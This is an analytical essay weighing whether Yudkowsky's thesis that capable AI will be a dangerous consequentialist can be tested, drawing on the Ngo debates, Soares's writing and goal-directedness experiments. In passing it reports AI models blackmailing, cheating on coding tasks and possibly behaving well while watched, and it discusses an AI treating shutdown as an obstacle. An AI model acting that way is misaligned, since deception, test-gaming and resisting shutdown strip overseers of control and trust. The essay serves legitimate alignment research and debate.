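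The argument depends on the words "first" and "by default" as much as on generality. The claim about shared patterns was always about the order in which training finds solutions, so it could never have supported a conclusion about what is possible. In a discussion with Yudkowsky that November about a summary of the debate, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had put the point this way: forecasting results and looking for ways round obstacles is the simplest way to get plans that change the world, so it is what people will build first.

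But the order in which systems arrive also depends on developers' choices. Even if training finds a general solution to a given task before a narrow one, developers may work on other tasks first because those tasks pay better or the data is available. They may also split a hard task into parts and train a separate system for each. Yudkowsky expects the profitable tasks to be among the dangerous ones. That is a judgement about the economy as well as about minds, and the argument about shared patterns does not establish it.

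### What depends on the comparison with humans

Ngo accepted that science involves modelling the world and reasoning about causes, but thought that both come in degrees. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, while a person acting in the physical world has to model far more. A scientist also needs much less influence over events than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the important thing is the equipment an AI needs to do any causal reasoning at all. If you asked people in the 16th century for an mRNA vaccine, he said, it would make little difference whether you wanted one dose or a hundred million, because nearly all the work is in becoming able to make the first.

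That is true of vaccines, but Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether causal reasoning requires the same large initial effort. Yudkowsky himself described an intermediate case, an AI with a separate part that reasons about causes only within one domain that its developers programmed in.

Ngo's example of a system in between was an AI trained on experiments that last hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the results but forget what it was doing after a week, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one. The example shows that an ability can extend past the limits of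 training, but not that it extends from days to years or from physics to politics.

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and then the best known of its kind, gave both Yudkowsky and Ngo some support. Yudkowsky had once argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AIs to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 generalised more, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued it should. But Ngo pointed out that it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. If generality means only breadth, GPT-3 suggests that an AI can have a good deal of it without having goals. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 combines a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and that he is worried about the deep ones.

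The argument therefore needs a way to tell deep patterns from shallow ones. Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. He wanted to say that a shallow model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but not how to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres, but he admitted that OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, had already shown these two abilities to be very close together.

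Ngo's broader objection is that traits which occur together in humans need not occur together in AI. Humans evolved while struggling to survive and competing for status, which would explain why they seek power whether or not science requires it. They also pass through what he called a genomic bottleneck. Genes can't carry what a person's parents learned, so each new human has to learn it again, which rewards a general ability to learn, while a neural network can keep what it has learned. Yudkowsky agreed that both differences are real and that ignorance can mislead people in either direction. Someone who doesn't know how abilities overlap will think them easier to separate than they are, but someone who doesn't know that the brain has separate parts for sight and hearing might assume that anything able to hear can also see.

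These objections matter because some parts of the argument are better supported than others. Yudkowsky can point to the task itself to support the claim that nanotechnology involves many unfamiliar subproblems, and experiments are connected to consequentialist cognition by definition. But he relies mainly on human evolution to argue that training finds shared patterns before separate solutions, and that those patterns extend as far as dealing with people.

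In his account, natural selection may first have raised intelligence through something like a taste for well-made flint handaxes. Outwitting other humans then became more valuable, which favoured the ability to model them. Our ancestors could also use this ability to model themselves, and this made their thinking more general. The genes that helped them make tools and scheme also made nuclear power stations possible, although none of them gained anything from nuclear power.

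Ngo proposed testing whether an AI trained in nanoengineering would follow the same path by comparing how much reward it would get during training from starting to model humans with how much it would get from becoming better at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky said humans had not acquired their abilities that way. Ngo replied that this was only because humans have to learn new goals in every generation. Yudkowsky didn't understand, Soares guessed that Ngo meant the genomic bottleneck, and they moved on without settling the point.

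Later that month Ngo offered a rival account of human evolution in a document where he and Yudkowsky exchanged comments. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and he thought the two lineages had separated too recently for a major change in how the brain works. He attributed human success to bigger brains, to small changes in motivation and attention that help people learn from each other, and to the culture that results. Because AIs learn from human culture from the beginning, he argued, we shouldn't expect them to gain suddenly from it later. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who also commented on the document, doubted one of his inferences. She thought that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving as a chimpanzee and doing science.

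Ngo's account, if correct, mostly weakens the idea that generality arrives suddenly. It doesn't change the fact that brains shaped on the savannah can do physics, which is good evidence that some abilities carry over to very different tasks. But humans are a poor guide to whether physics requires such abilities. Natural selection never trained anyone to do physics, so people had to do it with whatever general ability they already had. The same is true of chess, which turned out not to require general ability.

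Yudkowsky thinks he has better grounds than the comparison with evolution, but he has not published them in full. He told Ngo he wasn't sure he could explain how he knew that a narrow nanoengineer would not come first. In his comments on the document, he added that a correct list of what systems like GPT-3 lack would help people build dangerous AI, and that he didn't want to win the argument with an incorrect one. Withholding the list may be responsible, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the claim about what training finds first. This helps explain why Ngo kept asking what the theory had predicted in advance.

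## The case that the qualifiers make the thesis untestable

Critics object that even if the qualifiers follow from the argument, they postpone every test of the thesis until it is too late. Ngo raised a version of this objection on 14 September 2021, in the second conversation that Soares moderated, when he asked Yudkowsky what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. The theory is the mathematics behind consequentialist cognition. An agent that follows it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each plan and chooses the plan with the highest total. Yudkowsky expects any mind that is good at getting results to work roughly like this.

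### The request for advance predictions

Ngo wondered whether successes in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because creatures shaped to run around the savannah had gone to the Moon. When Ngo said he meant predictions people had made using the theory, Yudkowsky replied that there are few of these, because people have usually already predicted the same things for shallower reasons.

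Yudkowsky compared it to evolutionary psychology, which explains human minds by natural selection and predicts that people will enjoy things associated with reproduction, such as orgasms. He said that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, even if a sceptic can call it common sense. If human psychology had some other origin, people might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

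Yudkowsky's predictions from expected utility were equally familiar. People want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and act on both. If a regulation stops somebody from making money in one way, they look for another. Ngo thought it would be very strange for a theory to make such strong claims about things nobody can verify yet and shed no light on things they can. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major data points about general intelligence, natural selection and humans. People can reason carefully about what each theory implies for those two, or they can claim to be modest and rely on other theories without admitting it. Ngo thought the lack of data made it a more serious omission that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about either.

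Yudkowsky is right that familiar facts can support a theory, as Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's. But his examples don't favour his view over Ngo's, since Ngo also believes that people have preferences and look for ways round regulations. They disagreed about whether training a neural network to do hard science will produce a planner before it produces anything safer. Apollo is more relevant to this, but like the fact that humans can do physics, it shows that general abilities carry over to a distant task, not that the task requires them.

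Ngo had a good reason to want new predictions. He pointed out that people often overestimate how well a theory fits data they have already seen, and that Yudkowsky might be deriving his conclusions from the theory incorrectly. He later explained that he wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was a definite theory or an evocative metaphor, which is how he thinks people use "evolution" when they apply it to changes in culture. A reader of the published conversation suggested a riskier prediction. Bacteria can often turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A. If they use resources efficiently, they shouldn't spend energy doing both at once, and where they seem to, biologists should find that the apparent waste does something useful. Finding no such use would count against the theory. Finding one would show only that the mathematics describes living cells, which is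 still far from showing what training does to a neural network.

Yudkowsky did make one advance prediction about AI. He said that a large network trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and combine the two to divide limited resources between competing plans. Ngo passed over this because he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded. It deserved more attention, because solving novel problems is a much lower bar than a pivotal act. Researchers could look for such weights in systems far too weak to destroy the world. But Yudkowsky hedged the prediction with "by default, usually, roughly", and didn't say how many problems the network must solve or how novel they must be.

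### When other things happen first

Earlier in the same conversation, Ngo had brought up a case where AI had developed in a way that one of Yudkowsky's theories didn't anticipate. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky's main argument that AI could advance very quickly was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and so on. Over the next decade AI did advance quickly, but mostly because people trained larger neural networks on many more chips.

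Yudkowsky admitted that he had failed to foresee this, but did not think it had refuted his arguments. He said they were still correct about the situation they described, but "other things were also true" and happened first. He added that he had always presented self-improvement as a way for an already advanced AI to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human level. He still expects such self-improvement if people lose control of a sufficiently smart AI.

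Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make the argument much less relevant. If that assumption is false, he said, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect one. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly, which was one reason he kept asking Ngo to reword his summaries. He also conceded that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in a similar way. However, he considers consequentialism a much simpler idea than self-improvement and sees little connection between the two.

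A defender of the restricted thesis could respond to a surprise in the same way. Suppose that over the next 20 years, narrow programs and chatbots cure most diseases and help people solve the alignment problem, and none of them pursues goals of its own. The defender could say that the thesis was true of general and pivotal systems all along, but other things happened first. This history would not contradict the thesis, but anyone who had used it to forecast those 20 years would have been badly misled.

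Yudkowsky's order-of-arrival claim, that nothing safer will get there first, rules out this escape. His example, near the end of the conversation, is an AI that has to build a tiny machine or organism that can make two strawberries, identical down to their cells though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. He thinks the first AI able to do this will be "laserlike", his word for a system that steers coherently towards outcomes, and will end the world before anyone finds a safer method. A safe AI that made the strawberries first would prove him wrong.

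He was much less definite about what would happen before then. Soares tried to summarise him as confident that there would be no long period in which AI systems were better than shallow pattern-memorisers but not yet dangerous. Much of Ngo's hope depended on such a period, because people could use it to practise alignment and perhaps to save the world. Yudkowsky protested that his view allowed for such a period, and that if it happened he wouldn't "get to yell at reality".

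Some of his other expectations were easier to check. He said he expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, but two months later he said only that this would not surprise him in the least. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. He also wrote that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI could dramatically increase world GDP and people used it to do so, though he said no single principle ruled this out. He based these forecasts partly on how fast he expected AI to improve and how much he expected regulation to slow its use, so they could all fail without refuting the consequentialism thesis.

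### The evidence that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu ask for

In 2024, Matthew Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before AI kills everyone. He and his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize expanded on this the following year in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three co-founders have an obvious interest in the outcome, and they begin by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

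They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory backed by evidence, and for testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence. It would be unreasonable, they say, to ask the two to produce a hostile superintelligence. But they consider a theory of how neural networks learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligent ones. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then said that their theories had always been compatible with these developments.

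The book is mostly about what AIs will want rather than whether they will plan. Its authors expect AIs to have alien preferences that only partly overlap with what people want, and an online appendix lists six kinds of evidence, including that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, that an earlier Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and that xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and entirely human.

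If such incidents support the theory, though, the theory can't be unfalsifiable. Suppose it gave an 80% chance of incidents like these by 2025, and a rival theory gave 40%. Seeing them doubles the odds in favour of the first theory. Seeing none would have cut those odds to a third of what they were, because the first theory gave that outcome a 20% chance and the rival gave it 60%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't count bad behaviour as evidence for their view unless good behaviour would have been evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They say that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone today, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that is a fair reading, the theory made a testable prediction about present systems, and the prediction failed.

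S.K. rejects that reading in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply. S.K. argues that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so an AI that tried would gain nothing. S.K. also thinks the most advanced AIs probably know when people are testing them. This argument follows from the thesis, since a consequentialist would not attempt something it expected to fail. But it also means a harmless AI and a dangerous one would behave the same way until the dangerous one had a chance of success.

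Defenders of the restricted thesis therefore have an answer to many of the things that critics might point to:

| Observation | Why it would not refute the restricted thesis |
|---|---|
| A program makes superhuman scientific predictions and has no goals | It is narrow |
| A chatbot can discuss almost any subject and has no goals | It relies on shallow patterns |
| A capable AI never tries to escape | It would not expect to succeed |
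| AI greatly increases world GDP for years and harms nobody | The work did not need deep generality |

Any of these answers may be correct, and the argument from hard problems to general ability supports the first. The critics' best case is that together the answers leave very little that could refute the thesis before an AI is ready to perform a pivotal act. Two of the answers also depend on a distinction between deep and shallow abilities that nobody has defined precisely, so a defender can wait to see how a system behaves before deciding whether its abilities are deep or shallow.

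Yudkowsky could fall back on evolution, one of his two data points, but Barnett and colleagues dispute that evidence too. Like Ngo, they stress that genes can't pass on what an animal learns, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in a network. They therefore think gradient descent is more like human learning than like evolution, and gives developers far more control over the result. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of their essay objected that developers don't choose the connections themselves. They choose a way to score the network's outputs and a rule for updating it, and these are simple enough to fit in a genome. The objection is reasonable, but at most it makes evolution and gradient descent similar enough for the human case to count as weak evidence.

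### Comparing a theory with its rivals

Some defenders argue that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that predicts the same things, which makes the rival just as unfalsifiable. Suppose one person believes that pivotal AI will be a dangerous consequentialist and another believes it will be a safe tool. If they expect to see the same things until somebody builds it, the lack of a test is no reason to prefer the safe tool. These defenders add that people worried about AI did make predictions that differed from those of people who thought human-level AI was far off.

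Popper used "falsifiable" differently. For him, a theory's potential falsifiers belong to that theory alone, and evidence can refute one theory more easily than its rival. For example, "no swan is black" and "there is a black swan somewhere" contradict each other, but only the first is falsifiable. A black swan would refute it, while no search, however long, could strictly refute the second.

Yudkowsky makes a different point about the same asymmetry in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), a dialogue about demands for empirical support. Suppose one person believes a coin is fair and another believes it always lands heads. A single toss might refute the second belief but can't refute the first, and this is no reason to assume that coins you find in the street always land heads. He concludes that it is convenient for a belief to be easy to falsify, but that other properties matter too,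 and some true beliefs are not easy to falsify.

More tosses would help test whether the coin is fair, however. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times more likely if the coin always lands heads than if it is fair. So evidence can count heavily against the fair-coin theory even though no result contradicts it. Similarly, we shouldn't expect one observation to settle a thesis that its proponents qualify with "by default", but we do need observations that are more likely if it is false than if it is true.

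Popper's definition is about whether a theory forbids anything, while the comparison is about whether an observation could help us choose between two theories. Anyone deciding whether to build an AI needs the comparison. But critics of the restricted thesis can restate their complaint in those terms. People who held the unrestricted thesis disagreed with its rivals about programs like AlphaFold 2, and that disagreement could be checked. The qualifiers protected the thesis by removing this disagreement, since people who hold the restricted version agree with its rivals about all such programs.

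### Claims that are hard to check

A claim can be true even if nobody knows how to test it. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They list conditions a formal model must meet to be informative about the arguments for this hypothesis. Each condition makes the model considerably more complex, so evaluating the hypothesis formally might be extremely difficult. *Extinction Risks from AI* takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but it raises the possibility that the danger, whether or not it is real, is "invisible to current scientific methods".

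One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the worrying behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to correct, until systems are very capable. The same reader complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another reader wished that Barnett and colleagues had answered the best version of the argument instead of the one in the book. This reader argued that even an AI whose preferences weren't especially alien could be dangerous, just because they differed from people's.

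In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a salesman for an investment scheme points out that everyone who withdrew their money after two years received 144% of what they had put in. He says the prediction that the next investors will do equally well is purely empirical, while the suspicion of fraud is unfalsifiable because a fraud might or might not collapse within two years. But an honest fund and a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, would both have paid out so far. Predicting the next payment therefore requires a theory about what the manager is doing.

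The comparison with AI is partly fair, because friendly behaviour from AIs that could not benefit from betraying anyone is weak evidence of how AIs that could benefit would behave. But people suspect Ponzi schemes because they have seen many others collapse, and nobody has seen an AI pass the threshold in the restricted thesis. Investigators can also test for fraud before a scheme collapses. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos first warned American regulators about Bernard Madoff in 2000, eight years before Madoff's fund failed. He couldn't say when it would fail, but he later showed that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more options contracts than existed.

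Defenders also argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, for example, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about someone running blindly towards a cliff. We may not know how fast they will run, so we can't say whether they will be dead in five seconds, but it still isn't reasonable to think they won't fall.

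In both cases we are confident about the outcome because we have tested the theory elsewhere. Physicists have measured the half-lives of a great many other atoms, and everyone has seen things fall. An astronomer who forecasts an asteroid impact can usually say where the asteroid will appear in the sky next week. So it is reasonable to ask Yudkowsky for a prediction that is specific to his theory and can be checked before the catastrophe he forecasts, but not to insist that he predict next year's products.

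### Three separate charges

People who call the restricted thesis unfalsifiable may be making any of three charges:

- Its proponents changed it after the evidence went against them.
- It forbids nothing that anyone can observe now.
- Its proponents are more confident than an untested theory allows.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims or made claims so vague that they fit anything, and say that "the result is the same". But a claim needs reinterpreting only if it ruled something out and evidence went against it, which can't happen to a claim that fits anything. Only a dated record of what Yudkowsky and Soares said can show which charge is right, if either is.

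The charge that the thesis rules out nothing we can observe now is nearly right about the restricted thesis on its own, but less fair to Yudkowsky's wider argument. If an AI limited to nanoengineering arrived before general AI, that would count heavily against the wider argument. Yudkowsky has also predicted what researchers will find inside networks that solve many novel problems. But the first test would probably come very late, and his prediction is worded too loosely to settle much.

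Overconfidence is the most serious of the three, and it can occur even if the thesis is true and falsifiable in principle. If two theories give the same probability to everything we see before the threshold, nothing we see should change the odds between them. People's confidence must then come from the arguments. That can be enough in mathematics, where others can check every step. But the argument from hard problems to general consequentialists has four steps, and someone who is 90% sure of each one, given those before it, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion. Defenders can reply that other arguments support the same conclusion, such as the argument that an AI can't learn nanotechnology from a million failed attempts. These help only as far as they don't share the same doubtful steps.

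Yudkowsky doesn't claim complete certainty. He told Ngo that he couldn't rule things out the way thermodynamics lets someone say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, but with less confidence than if he had a map. Yet he gave a very confident forecast when Ngo asked how likely it was that what Yudkowsky calls a miracle would save humanity. He put the chance below 10%, partly because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one.

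The same standard applies to his critics. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can resist control only in some circumstances, and they expect people to find and fix problems along the way. They compare such an AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Their evidence is that developers have made language models much more controllable from one version to the next. This supports their view of existing systems, but it doesn't show that the same methods will work on an AI powerful enough to defeat the people correcting it.

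## The case for replacing the threshold with a matter of degree

Nate Soares has defended a version of the thesis that needs no threshold. By November 2023, chatbots could discuss almost any subject without seeming to want anything, and people were asking when those who had expected goal-directed AI would change their minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares answered that these chatbots were also bad at long-horizon tasks, such as a large and unfamiliar engineering project or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He considers their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks more or less the same fact. On his view, people should have expected little wanting from the models of 2023, and should expect more as AIs get better at long tasks.

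### Wanting in the behaviorist sense

Soares says that an AI wants an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever its feelings or internal machinery. He illustrates this with an example adapted from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

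He argues, much as MIRI's *The Problem* does, that plans for long tasks keep failing, so only a system that returns to the same target after every surprise will finish those tasks. This persistence comes in degrees, as Ngo had said causal reasoning does. Even a chess program has some, because it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

Soares also makes a claim about which targets AIs will have, which he says he supports with even less argument. An AI needs to pursue something persistently to do well at long tasks, but not necessarily what its developers trained it to pursue. Humans evolved to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, which used to lead to having many descendants. The invention of birth control showed that descendants had never been the target. An AI might similarly end up with a tangle of goals that happened to coincide with success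 in training. It would then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to those goals.

A claim about degrees can be tested on existing systems because it applies to all of them. The restricted thesis rules out only a non-consequentialist system above the threshold, whereas Soares's claim predicts that of any two systems, the one that is better at long tasks will tend to be more persistent. Eight models give 28 pairs to compare. One exception wouldn't refute a correlation, but if half the pairs were exceptions, there would be no correlation. Soares's claim also doesn't need to exempt AlphaFold 2. It answers one question at a time, has no long task to finish and shows no sign of wanting anything, as the claim would lead us to expect.

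### If the claim is nearly a tautology

Soares also calls his point "almost tautological", which threatens this advantage. If finishing a long task and wanting an outcome both mean reaching an outcome despite obstacles, then no system could finish a long task without wanting an outcome. The claim would be irrefutable but uninformative, like the statement that Euler's formula holds for all "Eulerian" polyhedra.

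Several questions would still be open, including how many obstacles long tasks contain. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and an AI has a 1% chance of ruining it at each step. It will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. If it can notice and repair almost all its mistakes, it will usually succeed, and this is the persistence that Soares has in mind. But an AI that never repairs anything will still succeed 37% of the time if its chance of a mistake at each step is 0.1% instead of 1%. Progress on long tasks could therefore come from making fewer mistakes, unless the tasks keep involving surprises that no amount of care would prevent. Researchers can test whether progress comes from fewer mistakes or better repair by putting obstacles in an AI's way.

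We also can't tell from the definitions whether an AI that works around a broken tool will work around a person who asks it to stop, or whether it is pursuing the outcome its user asked for. The danger depends on the answers to these questions, so the part of Soares's view that is true by definition isn't enough to establish it.

### The moving horizon

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, asked Soares to name a task that AIs won't be able to do until they want things, and to say what point AI would have to reach for him to change his mind. Christiano suspected the answer would be something like going to the Moon, and that Soares would still be writing similar posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

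Another commenter replied with a test that Soares had suggested elsewhere. Developers would train a model only on data from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect the next generation of models to arrive at the indirect answers that researchers found later, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. That prediction was definite, but it was about original thought, and a model could pass the test without wanting anything. AIs have since proved new mathematical theorems, so using originality as the threshold is also risky.

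Christiano's suspicion would be justified if every task stopped counting as long-horizon once an AI could do it, but a fixed scale prevents this. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR put the best model it had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a little under an hour, and estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models have gone much further. Most of the tasks involve software, and a time horizon doesn't show whether a model wants anything, but it measures one side of Soares's correlation with a number that nobody can reinterpret afterwards.

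Another commenter asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others, and offered their own. They gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI would be able to write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, they were 85% confident that an AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, which implies about a 60% chance of both. They also predicted that by the same date somebody would have offered a new defence of MIRI's views.

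Somebody objected that the disagreement was almost entirely over the term "tool-like", and that defining it precisely might require new science. The forecaster answered that a bet needs only people willing to judge it, and suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. This seems right, because Soares must have based his judgment that the chatbots of 2023 did not want much on something he observed, and other people could look for the same thing in later models.

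### Goals that a user can change

Christiano's more serious objection was that language models already wanted things by Soares's definition. If a user asks a model how to achieve X and then describes an obstacle, the model suggests a way round it. But if the user asks for Y instead, the model helps with Y. Arguments about AI risk assume that people can't control what an AI wants, but users can change what a language model wants in this sense by typing a different request. Christiano thought Soares made his claim plausible by using a weak definition of wanting, then relied on a stronger one to make it alarming.

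One defender of Soares replied that we can first establish that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and then discuss the separate issue of whether people will be able to see and choose what future AIs want. This defender agreed that an AI would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt told it to want and its reasoning remained visible. The defender can therefore still claim that ability goes with wanting, but has conceded that this correlation alone does not imply danger.

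Another critic described how a long project could succeed even if the model working on it had no long-term goal. Suppose a project lasts six months, and a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how useful it seems for the final result. The AI might aim only for a good next rating. The critic compared such an AI to an employee who does what the manager asks while the manager worries about the company's future. Software can do the manager's job by repeatedly prompting a model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and summarise the results.

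Soares had anticipated part of this in an earlier comment, where he argued that reality is too chaotic for anyone to write down a full plan in advance, just as nobody can write down a whole game of chess before it starts. Something has to keep thinking as results come in, he said, and that is what people need to align. The critic answered that people can keep asking the model what to do next. Asking again after each surprise keeps something thinking, and it doesn't obviously give the model a goal that lasts from one question to the next. It is an empirical question whether such a system can compete with one that has learned to pursue the final result, and the critic accepted that it might be less efficient.

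### Three things to measure

This exchange shows why it matters which behaviour an experiment measures:

| Measure | Example | What Soares's view implies |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence towards an assigned goal | A model rebuilds a tower each time it falls | It should increase with ability at long tasks |
| Pursuit of a goal of the model's own | A model does what it thinks will score well, against its user's wishes | Likely in models that are good at long tasks, though he argues for this only briefly |
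| Misbehaviour | A model breaks a promise or cheats on a test | No definite prediction, because a model with bad goals may behave well when misbehaving would not pay |

The consequentialism thesis makes the same predictions if we treat it as a matter of degree. A high score on persistence towards an assigned goal supports the thesis but not the fear behind it, because a safe tool could also score highly. If a model were very good at long tasks but scored low on persistence, that would count against both.

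### Persistence towards an assigned goal

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by defining goal-directedness as the share of its abilities that a model actually uses:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

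Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skills would allow 17, and it manages 16. Its goal-directedness is 1/2, because it achieves half the improvement over chance that its skills allow. A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as its skills allow, so a clumsy model can score higher than a brilliant one.

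The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three to five blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In one task, a model had to build two towers as close in height as possible while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The researchers also tested each model on the separate parts of a task and simulated the combined result, to estimate how well it would do if it fully used its abilities.

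Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and both scored very highly on the task with random actions and interruptions. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, and this order mostly matched how far they got in rebuilding a tower that kept falling. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved, but not to the height its measuring skills would have allowed.

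These results give Soares some support. The models lost points when they had to keep a small job going inside a bigger one, so better persistence would have improved their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the longest time horizon in METR's list that March. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, did about as well, while GPT-4o could build any towers it was told to build but did no better than other models when it also had to choose them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness and task performance are different things, which helps address the worry that Soares's claim is a tautology. They left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these kept inventing the program's replies. Plotting goal-directedness against time horizon for many more models would test Soares's claim directly.

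*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to Soares's definition by changing the environment around an agent. The agent coped well when the changes left a task equally hard, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. It did worse on harder tasks, and its behaviour was also affected by things that looked like goals but had nothing to do with the task. Soares had given the same example of weak wanting, a system that wanders off after every shiny new thing. An agent may also lose its goal gradually over longer periods, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues call goal drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*.

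None of these experiments can detect a goal that the model has apart from its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model whose training rewarded short answers might stop measuring blocks because it is pursuing brevity. It would then look undirected while pursuing a different goal.

### Whether mistakes point in one direction

The strongest evidence against Soares comes from research on how models fail. A model that steadily pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

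error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Mistakes became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Long attempts at a question were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

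Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their mistakes were equally or less coherent, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there. A system that competently pursued a wrong goal would show the reverse. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue bad goals.

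However, incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model can become more incoherent while its behaviour becomes more reliable. For example, a small model might have an error of 0.40, made up of 0.30 bias and 0.10 variance, while a larger one has an error of 0.10, made up of 0.04 bias and 0.06 variance. The larger model's incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small one, but its answers vary less and are right much more often. Soares's claim is about how reliably an AI reaches its target, so it depends on the total error and not only on incoherence.

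The result for longer attempts at the same question is harder to explain away, because accuracy hardly changed. Yet Soares could accept Hägele and colleagues' explanation of the general pattern, which is that small deviations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. They demonstrated one form of correction by averaging o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, which reduced the variance in proportion to group size. An AI usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them and start again. If AIs keep getting better at long tasks anyway, something must be correcting their mistakes or preventing them. When an AI corrects its own mistakes, it does what Soares calls reorienting towards a target, but tests and human reviewers can also do some of the correcting.

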